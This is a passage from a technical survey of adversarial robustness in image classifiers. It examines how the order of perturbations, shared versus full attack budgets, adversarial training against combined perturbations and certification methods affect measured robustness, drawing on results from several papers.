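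The greedy search is another possible explanation, because it optimises the perturbations in the order they are applied. Choosing the hue before the rotation can lead to a different hue and angle than choosing the rotation first, even when the two perturbations commute. The scheduler may therefore have found orders in which greedy search works well, and not only orders that give the attacker more damaging images to choose from.

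A joint search would remove this effect, but scheduling still raised the success rate of all six perturbations against the noise-trained ResNet50 by 14.3 points in Hsiung and colleagues' joint search, compared with 8.2 in greedy search. This is some evidence that joint optimisation doesn't make order unimportant in general. The evidence is not strong, because their joint search was too weak to match noise alone on some networks, and a good order can improve a weak search more than a strong one.

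### Order in experiments from 2026

In attacks on models that match pictures with captions, the order of application cannot matter, because one perturbation changes the words and the other changes the pixels. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, replaced one word in the caption and added noise of up to 2/255 to the picture. Any altered caption can go with any altered picture, so the same pairs are possible in either order. The order of optimisation still matters, because each step uses the previous step's output when it tries to make the picture and caption match less well.

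Ren and colleagues built the attacks on one model, ALBEF, and tested them on others. The table gives success rates. An attack succeeds if the model no longer ranks the correct match first.

| Target model | Finding the caption: text first | Image first | Finding the picture: text first | Image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT | 52.52% | 41.60% | 60.24% | 51.10% |
| CLIP-CNN | 56.69% | 49.94% | 65.88% | 58.34% |
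| TCL | 63.65% | 62.44% | 72.88% | 71.88% |

A gap of almost 11 points can thus arise even when the attacker can reach the same inputs in either order. Ren and colleagues suggest that the text attack carries over better to other models, and that changing the text first gives the image attack a better target. The gap is only about one point for TCL, which fuses images and text as ALBEF does, whereas the CLIP models encode them separately. Order may therefore affect how well the attack transfers to a different kind of model more than how well it works on ALBEF itself.

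Order makes a much larger difference when one of the steps is compression, and both causes are present. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, a ResNet-18 has 79.26% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy falls to 8.46% when JPEG compression is followed by one step of FGSM, but only to 45.86% when FGSM comes first.

The two figures may not use the same amount of noise. Elsewhere the paper reports 8.46% accuracy for compression followed by noise of 0.06. In the reverse order, the noise left 23.38% accuracy before compression, and the paper's results for FGSM alone suggest that this took a noise budget of about 0.04. At 0.04, compression followed by noise leaves 19.50% accuracy, so the gap between the two orders would be about 26 points instead of 37.

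Most of the remaining difference comes from compression undoing the noise. At 0.04, compressing first lowers accuracy by only 3.3 points compared with FGSM alone, while compressing afterwards raises it by about 22. The noise was computed without accounting for compression, so it wasn't chosen to survive it. An attacker who expected the compression could use an approximate gradient through it and might recover part of those 22 points. The rest would come from a difference in which images each order can produce, because compression discards detail that earlier noise can't restore.

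Even recent tools for testing combinations may leave the order fixed. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests four perturbations at six strengths each, counting zero, and searches the 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations for ones that cause many errors while keeping the inputs close to the originals. The perturbations are ordinary corruptions at preset strengths, not gradient attacks. Varying the order as well would give 18,321 distinct sequences, about 14 times as many. For images, the formula applies speckle noise first, then glass blur, brightness and pixelation. Blur and pixelation both average neighbouring pixels, so they weaken the noise applied before them.

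## Shared budgets and full budgets

If an attacker may both warp an image and add noise to it, the threat model must define how much of each is allowed. This choice can matter more than the order in which the two are applied. Jordan and colleagues varied both limits when they attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained against noise combined with flow.

| Noise (levels out of 255) | Flow (pixels) | Accuracy |
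|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.20% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 22.03% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% |

An attack using half of each budget did less damage than flow alone, while one using both full budgets reduced accuracy to 9.74%. The 18.5-point difference between the half-budget and full-budget attacks is about twice the largest gap that Hsiung and colleagues found between two attack orders, though they used a different network and dataset.

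Jordan and colleagues also plotted accuracy for many pairs of noise and flow limits, and the lines of equal accuracy were nearly straight. If they were exactly straight and parallel, accuracy would change steadily in one direction between "all noise" and "all flow", and no fixed split would lower accuracy more than the stronger of those two attacks. An attacker who chooses a new split for every image might still do better, because average accuracy doesn't show which split works best on each image.

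### Two kinds of noise against a linear classifier

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for linear classifiers and two kinds of ℓp noise, an attacker gains nothing even by choosing the split separately for each image. A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, and the sign of the score determines the class. An attack succeeds if it pushes the score past zero, so the attacker's strength depends only on the largest change in score they can cause.

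Call that largest change M₁ for one kind of noise at full budget and M₂ for the other. Multiplying a noise budget by β multiplies every allowed change by β, and a linear score responds in proportion. An attacker who spends a share β on one kind and the rest on the other can therefore change the score by at most

$$\beta M_1+(1-\beta)M_2\ \le\ \max(M_1,M_2).$$

The left side is linear in β, so it is largest at β = 0 or β = 1, where the adversary uses only one type of perturbation. The shared-budget adversary and the union adversary therefore cause errors on exactly the same inputs (Tramèr and Boneh, Claim 3).

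For example, a classifier might have two input pixels with weights 3 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best noise changes both pixels by 0.1. Under an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, the best noise changes only the pixel with weight 3, by 0.15.

| Noise allowed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.40 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Half of each | 0.20 + 0.225 = 0.425 |
| All of each | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 |

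If b = −1, the image (0.4, 0.4) has a score of 0.6. Either noise alone, or any split of the budget between them, can change the score by at most 0.45, so the classifier is still correct. With both noises at full budget, the attacker can move the image to (0.15, 0.30), where the score is −0.25 and the classifier is wrong.

Croce and Hein give a geometric version of the argument. A linear classifier splits the space of images in two with a flat boundary. If both balls of noise lie on the correct side, so does their convex hull, which is the shared-budget set. The later paper *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses this fact to justify training against only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise when the goal is to also resist noise in the norms between them.

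A larger reachable set is thus not always more dangerous. In the example, noise that uses half of each budget can lower the first pixel by 0.125 and the second by 0.05. Neither kind of noise can do this alone, but it lowers the score less than the best ℓ1 noise does. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) combines additive noise with a function applied to the image, and proves that the combined set is larger than the union. Such a proof alone cannot show that the combined attack fools more models.

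Claim 3 also holds for a network that is linear around the image. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are linear within each of many flat-sided regions. These regions are convex, so one that contains both balls of noise also contains every mixture of them. This does not establish that a real network's regions are that large.

### Why rotations are different

For ℓ∞ noise mixed with RT, Tramèr and Boneh proved that sharing a budget does help the attacker, even against linear classifiers. Their proof uses a simple statistical model of the data. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

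- one strong feature x₀, which is usually close to y;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With α = 2 and 3,072 weak features, each feature has a mean of only ±0.036 and is almost useless alone. But their sum is on average two standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the correct label about 97.7% of the time.

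ℓ∞ noise of size 2η, or about 0.07 here, moves the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so they all point to the wrong label. It barely affects the strong feature, whose size is about 1. RT has the opposite strengths. Rearranging the weak features leaves their distribution unchanged, so RT can only swap the strong feature with another. The RT budget N is the number of positions that the strong feature can occupy, including its own. Shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis give N = 49.

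A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists noise, but RT can hide that feature among the weak ones. Ignoring all N positions makes a classifier resistant to RT, but noise then defeats it. For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 features, Tramèr and Boneh estimate that a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, while any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

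Their Theorem 4 concerns linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. If N is greater than 2, the shared-budget adversary causes strictly more errors than the union adversary. To prove it, they construct an input that survives both attacks separately but not the mixture. Write U for the largest change in score that full-budget noise can cause. In the constructed input,

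1. the correct label leads by 1.1U, so noise alone leaves a lead of 0.1U;
2. the most damaging swap costs exactly U, so RT alone also leaves 0.1U;
3. that swap needs only two positions, the strong feature's own and one other, so it uses a share 2/N of the RT budget and leaves 1 − 2/N of the noise budget.

The mixed attack therefore changes the score by (2 − 2/N)U. With N = 49 this is 1.96U, more than the lead of 1.1U. The construction leaves some slack, so similar inputs fail in the same way, and such cases have a positive probability. The theorem does not quantify that probability.

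The swap does all of its damage with 4% of the RT budget. Real rotations can also do their full damage with only part of the budget. If the limit is 30° and the worst angle for some photograph is 6°, the attacker can use that angle with a fifth of the budget and still apply four fifths of the full noise. Noise doesn't work this way against a linear classifier, because half the noise does half the damage.

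The result therefore depends on how one divides a rotation. If using half the budget meant averaging the original picture with a fully rotated copy, the change to every pixel would scale with β, and the proof of Claim 3 would apply to rotations too. Even the choice between counting positions and counting pixels changes how much of the budget a shift uses. Moving the strong feature by at most one pixel in each direction allows 9 of the 49 positions, or 18% of the budget in the theorem. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, which scale the pixel limit instead, the same shifts use a third of the budget.

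### When two kinds of noise do more together

Claim 3 can also fail for noise if the classifier is not linear. Tramèr and Boneh show this in the same statistical model, with α = 2 and a strong feature that equals y about 97.7% of the time and −y otherwise. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 3/√d and an ℓ1 budget of 3.

The attacker can use two thirds of the budget for ℓ∞ noise, which shifts each weak feature by 2/√d and brings its mean to zero. The remaining third allows ℓ1 noise of size 1, enough to set the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

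Against the union, a non-linear classifier can do better. It takes the sign of

$$3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_i.$$

For a typical input with label +1, the strong feature contributes 3 and the weak features contribute 4. Full ℓ∞ noise takes 6 from the weak features and leaves 1. Full ℓ1 noise can reverse the strong feature, but its contribution cannot fall below −3, so the total is again about 1. The classifier stays right in both cases. Tramèr and Boneh put its accuracy against the union at 65% or more for at least 200 features. (Their ℓ1 attacker spends more than necessary on reversing the strong feature. A better attack lowers the figure to about 63% at 200 features, and the 65% holds from roughly 750.)

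No linear classifier could have this advantage, because the union and the mixture damage it equally (Claim 3). How much a shared budget helps against a trained network therefore has to be measured experimentally, even for noise.

### Tests on trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh tested the shared-budget adversary on networks they had trained on the worse of two perturbation types for each image. The ℓ∞ noise budget was 0.3 on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1. RT had the usual limits of 30° and 3 pixels. Tramèr and Boneh left out mixtures of noise on MNIST because those networks had learned to mask their gradients, which makes gradient attacks unreliable.

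| Test | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against the shared budget | Drop in points | Share of surviving images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and RT | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and RT | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 | 5% |

The two drops for RT agree with Theorem 4, and the true drops may be larger. Tramèr and Boneh tried every rotation and translation on a grid in the union test but sampled them at random in the mixed attack, so they may have missed some successful combinations there.

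They say the drop for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise agrees with Claim 3, and conclude that the mixture is no stronger than the union. The test used 1,000 images, so the drop is 31 images. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 1,000, the 95% margin of error on their difference would be about 4.3 points, and a drop of 3.1 points could easily be chance.

But the two attacks were almost certainly run on the same images, and the shared-budget set contains the union. With perfect searches, the mixed attack would fool every image that the union attacks fooled, so all 31 would be genuine extra failures. The margin would then be only about one point either way. Even with imperfect searches, chance would be a plausible explanation only if the mixed attack had missed about 110 images that the union attacks fooled, and had fooled about 140 that they did not.

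A better reason for doubt is that the mixed attack gave the attacker more attempts. The search may have missed successful union attacks on some of the 31 images. The breakdown by attack shows roughly how much extra searching helps. Tramèr and Boneh's own ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, left 63.1% accuracy, and adding two other ℓ1 attacks reduced this to 62.5%, which means they fooled the model on six more images. That is well short of 31, so the mixture probably has a small real advantage. One could settle this by giving the union attacks the same total number of restarts as the mixed attack and counting how many of the 31 images still survive.

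The network is thus close to linear in this respect, though perhaps not completely, so accuracy against a union of noise types is a fair guide to accuracy against a shared budget. Recent work still reports accuracy against the union. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), for example, reports 18.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise. That figure is a much poorer guide to accuracy when all three are applied to the same image at full budget.

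### The objection to splitting

Rowe and colleagues object that splitting the budget limits the attacker unreasonably. They show rotated and translated CIFAR-10 pictures with and without added ℓ∞ noise, and a person cannot tell the two versions apart. If the noise is invisible on a rotated picture, it is hard to see why the attacker should have to use less of it after rotating. Jordan and colleagues similarly argue that people who tolerate small amounts of noise and small rotations separately will probably tolerate them together.

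Allowing full budgets makes a large difference. In one of Rowe and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained on the union kept 49.86% accuracy against the union but only 14.25% against the full composition. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that the accuracy losses from rotation and translation (RT) and from ℓ∞ noise roughly add up when an attacker uses both. Results from Jordan and colleagues fit this. For their noise-trained network, adding the two separate losses predicts an accuracy of 15.8%, close to the 18.70% that remained under the combined attack.

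A union adversary could cause the same total loss if noise and RT always fooled different images, but they usually fool many of the same ones. In Tramèr and Boneh's test on 1,000 MNIST images, the network was wrong on 104 under noise, 144 under RT and 162 under at least one of them, so it was wrong on 86 under both. With that much overlap, if the losses add up, the combination must also fool images that neither perturbation fools alone.

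Rowe and colleagues also proved a theorem about full budgets, in nearly the same statistical model. It makes these assumptions:

- the strong feature equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise;
- there are d ≥ 24 features in all, and the weak ones have means ηy with η ≥ 1/√d;
- the ℓ∞ budget is 2η, and RT can move the strong feature to N = d/8 positions;
- the classifier is linear, with no constant term.

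Under these conditions, no classifier is right more than half the time against RT followed by noise. On clean inputs, however, adding up the weak features alone gives the right label about 99.9% of the time when η = 3/√d.

Their proof works out what the best linear classifier would look like, but a shorter argument is enough. The attacker moves the strong feature to the reachable position whose weight is smallest in absolute value, m. There it contributes at most m towards the correct label, and the noise takes off another 2ηm. Noise also turns the weak features against the label. Each of the N − 1 other reachable positions has a weight of at least m, so together they contribute at least η(N − 1)m towards the wrong label on average. The mean score in favour of the correct label is therefore at most

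$$m-2\eta m-\eta(N-1)m=m\,\big(1-\eta(N+1)\big).$$

If η(N + 1) is at least 1, this is zero or negative. The remaining randomness is symmetric, so the classifier is right at most half the time. With η = 1/√d and N = d/8, the condition holds from 47 features upwards. Rowe and colleagues give 24 because of an algebra error, but the difference doesn't matter for images of realistic size. The attacker also doesn't need N to be as large as d/8. The 49 positions from shifts of up to 3 pixels are enough for any image with up to 2,500 features, including a 784-pixel MNIST digit.

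The theorem is weaker evidence than it seems that combining perturbations is dangerous. Noise with a budget of 2η already reverses every weak feature. In their version of the model, Tramèr and Boneh estimate an average error of at least 42.5% when noise and RT are used separately, for both linear and non-linear classifiers. The union adversary therefore leaves every classifier little better than chance, and full composition has little accuracy left to remove.

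### The case for splitting

A shared budget holds the attacker's total strength roughly constant, so any extra errors must come from combining the perturbations. With full budgets, some or all of the extra errors may come from the larger allowance. In the extreme case of the two-pixel classifier, both noises at full budget produce a change of 0.85, which ℓ∞ noise alone could achieve with a budget of 0.2125 instead of 0.1. The drop of 21.2 points that Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST with a shared budget is therefore cleaner evidence of extra danger from combining noise and RT than the larger drop that Rowe and colleagues found with full budgets.

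The weak point of this defence is the word "roughly", because splitting a budget treats 30° of rotation and 4/255 of noise as equally strong. Researchers chose each limit separately, and nothing guarantees that they are equal. In Jordan and colleagues' table, full flow did much more damage than full noise. Half of each may have done worse than flow alone because it replaced some of the flow with less damaging noise. A quarter of the flow budget added to full noise lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, whereas a quarter of the noise budget added to full flow lowered it by only 2.3.

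Full budgets make most sense when the perturbations have separate causes, as camera tilt and poor lighting do, because a large change in one does not reduce the other. For example, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests systems that estimate an object's position and orientation from images. It sets separate limits for rotation (10° either way) and contrast (a factor from 0.7 to 1.4), and searches both together.

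If the limits instead represent how much change a person would tolerate, the argument for full budgets weakens as the number of steps grows. A 30° rotation leaves a handwritten 6 readable, but six in a row turn it into a 9. Two different perturbations are unlikely to change the correct label, but checking each one separately does not prove that their combination preserves it. Researchers can also compare the strength of combined attacks using measures of how different two pictures look to people.

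An evaluator can also test many pairs of limits, as Jordan and colleagues did, and record which images fail at each pair, instead of choosing one rule. The accuracy under full budgets is the accuracy at the pair with both limits at their maximum. The accuracy under a shared budget is the fraction of images that fail at none of the pairs whose shares add up to one, since the attacker can choose a different split for each image.

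## Training and certifying models against combinations

Adversarial training works with any reachable set, so a trainer who expects both noise and rotations can train on images with one perturbation each or on images with both. Most published methods use one per image. Networks trained this way can do well against a union of the two perturbation types and still fail when an attacker applies both to the same image.

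### Training on one perturbation per image

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies for several perturbation types. Both attack every training image once with each type. "Max" then trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, and "avg" trains on all of them. With k types and reachable sets R₁ to R_k, the two losses for an image are

$$\text{max: }\ \max_{i}\ \max_{x'\in R_i(x)}L(\theta,x',y),\qquad\qquad \text{avg: }\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\in R_i(x)}L(\theta,x',y).$$

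Only the max strategy, which trains on the highest loss across perturbation types, matches the union adversary, which picks the most damaging type for each input. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 under noise and 1.8 under rotation, and another has a loss of 1.0 under each. Both have an average loss of 1.0, so the avg strategy treats them as equal, but the second is better under max because its highest loss is 1.0 rather than 1.8.

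Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found both strategies unreliable for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, chooses among the norms at every gradient step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest by that norm's measure of size, and project the result onto that norm's ball.
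3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and continue from there.

Multi steepest descent can take an ℓ∞ step, then an ℓ1 step, then another ℓ∞ step. Every candidate ends inside one of the three balls, so a union adversary could also have used the final perturbation, even though mixing the steps resembles adding two kinds of noise. The method is a better search of the union, and it never trains on sums of perturbations at full budget.

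The table gives accuracy against the union of the three norms, on 1,000 test images per dataset.

| Dataset | Max | Avg | Multi steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42.1% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Max did worse than avg on CIFAR-10, even though it targets the union directly. Maini and colleagues attribute this to computing each attack separately, without using the perturbations that the other norms allow, and to training runs that settle on a poor balance between the norms. On MNIST the networks also masked their gradients. Nearly all of them kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks, and a gradient-free attack caused most of the further drop. Max was also difficult to tune. Only 10% of the max settings tried on MNIST exceeded 40% accuracy against the union, while about 40% of the settings for multi steepest descent exceeded 50%.

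### Union training under a composed attack

Rowe and colleagues tested whether training on a union also protects against a composition. They used a loss called TRADES, which has two terms:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in R(x)}L(f(x),f(x')).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's output from its output on that image, and β sets the weight of this term. The networks share an architecture and differ in the set R(x) used for training. The "alternating" scheme randomly picks noise, RT, or RT followed by noise for each image.

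The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at β = 6, with the usual limits of 30° and 3 pixels, noise of about 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean | Noise | RT | Union | RT, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 84.92% | 56.63% | 18.51% | 11.19% | 4.49% |
| RT only | 94.91% | 0.01% | 81.98% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Union (max) | 84.72% | 54.77% | 77.39% | 53.65% | 20.43% |
| Composition only | 82.77% | 44.47% | 68.01% | 42.81% | 23.69% |
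| Alternating | 83.65% | 54.00% | 76.01% | 53.53% | 40.24% |

The union-trained and alternating networks are almost equally accurate against the union, but the alternating network is about twice as accurate under composition. Their scores on noise, RT and the union would not have predicted that gap. The three networks rank in the same order under a stronger noise attack, Adaptive AutoAttack, with accuracies of 35.33% for alternating training, 19.40% for composition-only training and 14.25% for union training.

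Alternating training also took less time (about 30 hours on one GPU, compared with 47 for composition only and 50 for the union) because it needs just one kind of attack for each image and a third of the images need no noise.

### Why composed images alone were not enough

Oddly, the network trained only on compositions did worse under composition than the alternating one. It also did worse on everything else, including noise alone and RT alone, although the composed set contains both. A conflict between robustness to compositions and robustness to single perturbations can't explain this, so something probably went wrong in training.

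One possible explanation is the weight on the composed images. The alternating network was trained on them a third of the time, so at β = 6 their average weight was only 2. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered the composition-only network's accuracy under composition from 30.12% to 23.69%, but raised the alternating network's from 37.60% to 40.24%. Composed images may be too hard to learn from when they make up the whole second term.

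The results on MNIST, an easier dataset, fit this. Under composition, training only on compositions scored higher than alternating training at β = 1 (71.37% vs. 68.60%) and β = 3 (73.74% vs. 72.70%), but lower at β = 6 (72.54% vs. 75.38%). A composition-only run on CIFAR-10 at β = 2 would test this directly. The published tables give one result per setting without repeats, so the smaller gaps could be chance.

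The search used during training, Worst-on-Worst, may also matter. It adds noise only to the worst of ten random settings, so the network rarely trains on noisy pictures that are upright and centred, or on mild rotations that cause errors only once noise is added. Alternating training includes the noisy upright pictures but not the mild rotations.

Rowe and colleagues suggest that alternating avoids over-optimising for one perturbation type. They also measured how much each network's outputs changed when they rotated and shifted an image. Among the networks trained to resist noise, the alternating network's outputs changed least. This stability plausibly helps explain why that network withstands compositions, but not why the composition-only network failed to learn the same stability from images that were all rotated or shifted.

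### Training on chains of six perturbations

Generalised adversarial training, the method of Hsiung and colleagues, applies all five semantic perturbations and ℓ∞ noise in sequence to every training image, with seven gradient steps for each perturbation. The images in a batch share one order, which is either random or chosen by the scheduler described earlier. Training from scratch was unstable, so the method fine-tunes a network already trained against ℓ∞ noise.

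The table compares three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack supplies the noise in the third column, and the last two columns use scheduled attacks.

| Training | Clean | Noise alone | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| All six, random order | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| All six, scheduled order | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

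The gain against semantic perturbations is large, but accuracy under noise alone falls by 7 to 10 points. On ImageNet, random-order training similarly raised accuracy against all six scheduled perturbations from 2.8% to 11.8% and lowered accuracy under noise alone from 28.9% to 20.9%.

Scheduling the order nearly doubled the training time on eight GPUs, to 28 hours for the ResNet50 and 55 for a larger network, WideResNet34. For the ResNet50, it added 3.0 points against all six perturbations and 3.2 against noise alone, but only 0.6 against the semantic ones. For the WideResNet34, it added 1.8 points against all six and 2.2 against noise alone, but performance against the semantic ones fell by 1.1. Scheduling therefore seems to improve almost only resistance to noise. Perhaps the scheduler often put noise late, so the network trained on harder noise. If so, random orders with noise always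 last would give the same benefit without the extra training time.

Hsiung and colleagues argue that the scheduler and component-wise PGD are both essential, based on a further experiment. They applied semantic perturbations to the training images with random strengths and in random order, then ran ordinary adversarial training on the results. The best WideResNet34 trained this way had 9.8% accuracy against all six scheduled perturbations, compared with 20.1% for generalised adversarial training with random orders and 21.9% with scheduled ones. Choosing the strengths by gradient clearly helps, but the scheduler adds less than two percentage points.

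The drop in accuracy on noise alone may be avoidable. Under PGD, the random-order ResNet50 scored 10.8 points lower than the noise-trained model it started from. Rowe and colleagues' composition-only network scored 12.2 points lower than their noise-trained network, while their alternating network scored 2.6 points lower. The budgets and architectures differ, but the comparison suggests that replacing some of the six-step chains with plain noisy images could reduce the drop, and it would also make training faster.

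### Multi-attack training in 2026

Newer methods train against many more perturbation types, but usually apply them one at a time. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a network against 21 attacks, including fog, blur, JPEG compression and three kinds of ℓp noise. A bandit algorithm picks one attack for each training step. It favours attacks whose recent use lowered the losses, including those for other attacks, but still occasionally tries neglected ones.

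On CIFAR-10 this gave an average robust accuracy of 51.79%, compared with 51.41% for picking attacks at random. Both figures varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so choosing attacks carefully has little visible effect on average robust accuracy, though it raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The time saving comes from using one attack per step. PCGrad, which computes the gradients for all 21 attacks at every step and removes the conflicts between them, reached 52.07% but took about 20 times as long.

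Wang and colleagues also tried cycling through the attacks in a fixed order during training, which gave a score of 51.23%. Each image carried only one perturbation, so the attacks were not applied in sequence to the same image. The score is a weighted average over attacks tested separately, so it does not measure robustness to a union or a composition of attacks.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) offers an explanation of why resistance to noise and resistance to colour changes conflict. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For small budgets, the damage noise can do is proportional to the length of g, and the damage a colour change can do is proportional to the part of g that points along colour directions. For the model to tell the classes apart, g must also have a component of a certain size along some useful direction u. If u lies partly along the colour directions,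 a model that is insensitive to colour has to get that component from the rest of u, which requires a longer g and makes the model more vulnerable to noise.

For ℓ2 noise, if u makes an angle φ with the colour directions, the shortest possible g becomes 1/sin φ times as long, which is twice as long at 30°. The argument concerns each type of perturbation separately but extends to combinations. To first order, a union adversary, which uses only one type at a time, can raise the loss by the larger of the two types' individual effects, while an attacker who uses both at full budget can raise it by their sum.

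The TaFD network is designed to avoid the conflict by using separate filters for the two kinds of attack. A small classifier predicts which kind an image has undergone, and the network sends the image to the matching filters. On CIFAR-100, it keeps 13.6% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise and 37.4% against a colour attack. Two earlier methods were more uneven, with one keeping 25.5% against the noise and 2.9% against the colour attack, and the other keeping 4.7% and 30.3%.

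The main score is again an average over separate attacks. Composition would be particularly hard for this design, because an image with both a colour shift and noise would still go to only one specialised set of filters. *Robust CurveMoE* reports accuracy against a true union of three norms, but none of these 2026 scores measures the effect of two perturbations on the same image.

### What a certificate covers

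A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters a model's prediction for a given image. It gives a lower bound on the model's robustness, which an attack cannot provide. The proof also holds for every subset of that set, which is often enough to determine whether it covers more than one order of applying the perturbations.

Li and colleagues, whose work Rowe and colleagues cite as certifying compositions, build their proofs on randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier applies many random transformations to an image and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often. An attacker's transformation is resolvable if applying it and then a random transformation is equivalent to applying a single transformation with other parameters. Such an attack only shifts the distribution of the random parameters, and a small shift cannot overturn a large majority. The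 result holds with high confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the majority from samples.

Their certificate for brightness followed by contrast covers a brightness shift b and a contrast factor eᵏ if

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{k}{\sigma}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e^{k}b}{\tau}\right)^2}<\tfrac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_B)\right).$$

Here σ and τ are the spreads of the random contrast and brightness parameters, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. p̃_A and p̃_B are bounds, adjusted for the contrast factor, on the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up.

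Suppose σ and τ are both 0.3 and the leading label wins 90% of the time. The certificate then covers brightness shifts of up to 0.38 with no contrast change, but only up to 0.16 at a contrast factor of 1.3. The certified region is curved, so using more of one perturbation leaves less room for the other. To certify full budgets for both, the region has to contain the whole rectangle of allowed settings, including its corners.

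The formula applies to one order, but the earlier substitution of b/c for b converts it to the other if clipping is ignored. At a contrast factor of 1.3, the certified shift of 0.16 before the contrast step therefore equals a shift of 0.21 after it. The conversion is less favourable for factors below 1, since at a factor of 0.7 a shift of 0.2 after the contrast step equals a shift of 0.29 before it. A certificate for brightness of ±0.2 followed by contrast from 0.7 to 1.3 therefore does not cover the same budgets in the opposite order, but a certificate for brightness of ±0.29 followed by the same contrast range would.

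Li and colleagues also certify a chain of blur, brightness, contrast and translation. Blur, translation and the brightness-contrast adjustment commute, so the certificate covers these three steps in any order, apart from effects at the image's edges. The order of brightness and contrast within the adjustment is fixed.

Adding a second transformation usually lowers the share of images that a method can certify. The best methods compared in *General Lipschitz* (2023) certified 68% of test images for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, and 62% when the attacker could also shift brightness by up to 0.4 in either direction.

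### Certificates for rotation and noise

Rotation needs a different approach because interpolation makes it unresolvable. Li and colleagues sample many angles and find, for each rotated image, a radius R within which ℓ2 noise cannot change the prediction. If every other allowed rotation lies within R of a sampled one, the prediction is certified for the whole range of angles. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images for rotations up to 30°.

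The same proof can cover some noise added after the rotation. If every allowed rotation is within M of its nearest sample, ℓ2 noise of up to R − M is also harmless. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would use up a lot of that margin, since noise within that budget can have an ℓ2 size of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs that do not depend on random smoothing. Its method, Super-DeepG, treats each pixel's value as a function of the rotation angle. It samples angles and fits one straight line below the sampled values and another above them. It then uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change to move the lines far enough apart to bound the values between samples too. A verifier tries to prove that no image within these bounds changes the prediction. The bounds also admit images that no rotation could produce, so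 a failed proof does not mean that a successful attack exists. Super-DeepG achieved speed-ups of up to 526 times by avoiding the slow iterative steps of an earlier method, DeepG.

Cohen and colleagues describe the method for single transformations such as rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and note that compositions fit the same framework. The framework first computes where each pixel came from, then interpolates once. A certificate for a composition would therefore apply to the order of transformations used in that computation, but would not strictly apply to software that interpolates after every step.

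*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends bounds of this kind from two-dimensional transformations to changes of camera viewpoint. A homography is a map between two views of a flat surface, and it can combine rotation, shifts, scaling, shearing and perspective. Applying two homographies in sequence gives another homography. A certificate for a range of homographies therefore covers two camera movements in either order, provided that both results fall within the range and interpolation happens only once.

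Pixel bounds could also handle the combination that Rowe and colleagues trained against. Lowering every lower bound by ε and raising every upper bound by ε would include all images made by a rotation and then ℓ∞ noise. A successful proof would also cover noise followed by rotation, because the set already contains every image made in that order. The wider bounds would make the proof harder to complete, and a network with only 40% accuracy under PGD could not have a certified accuracy above 40%.

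## What a robustness score means in each setting

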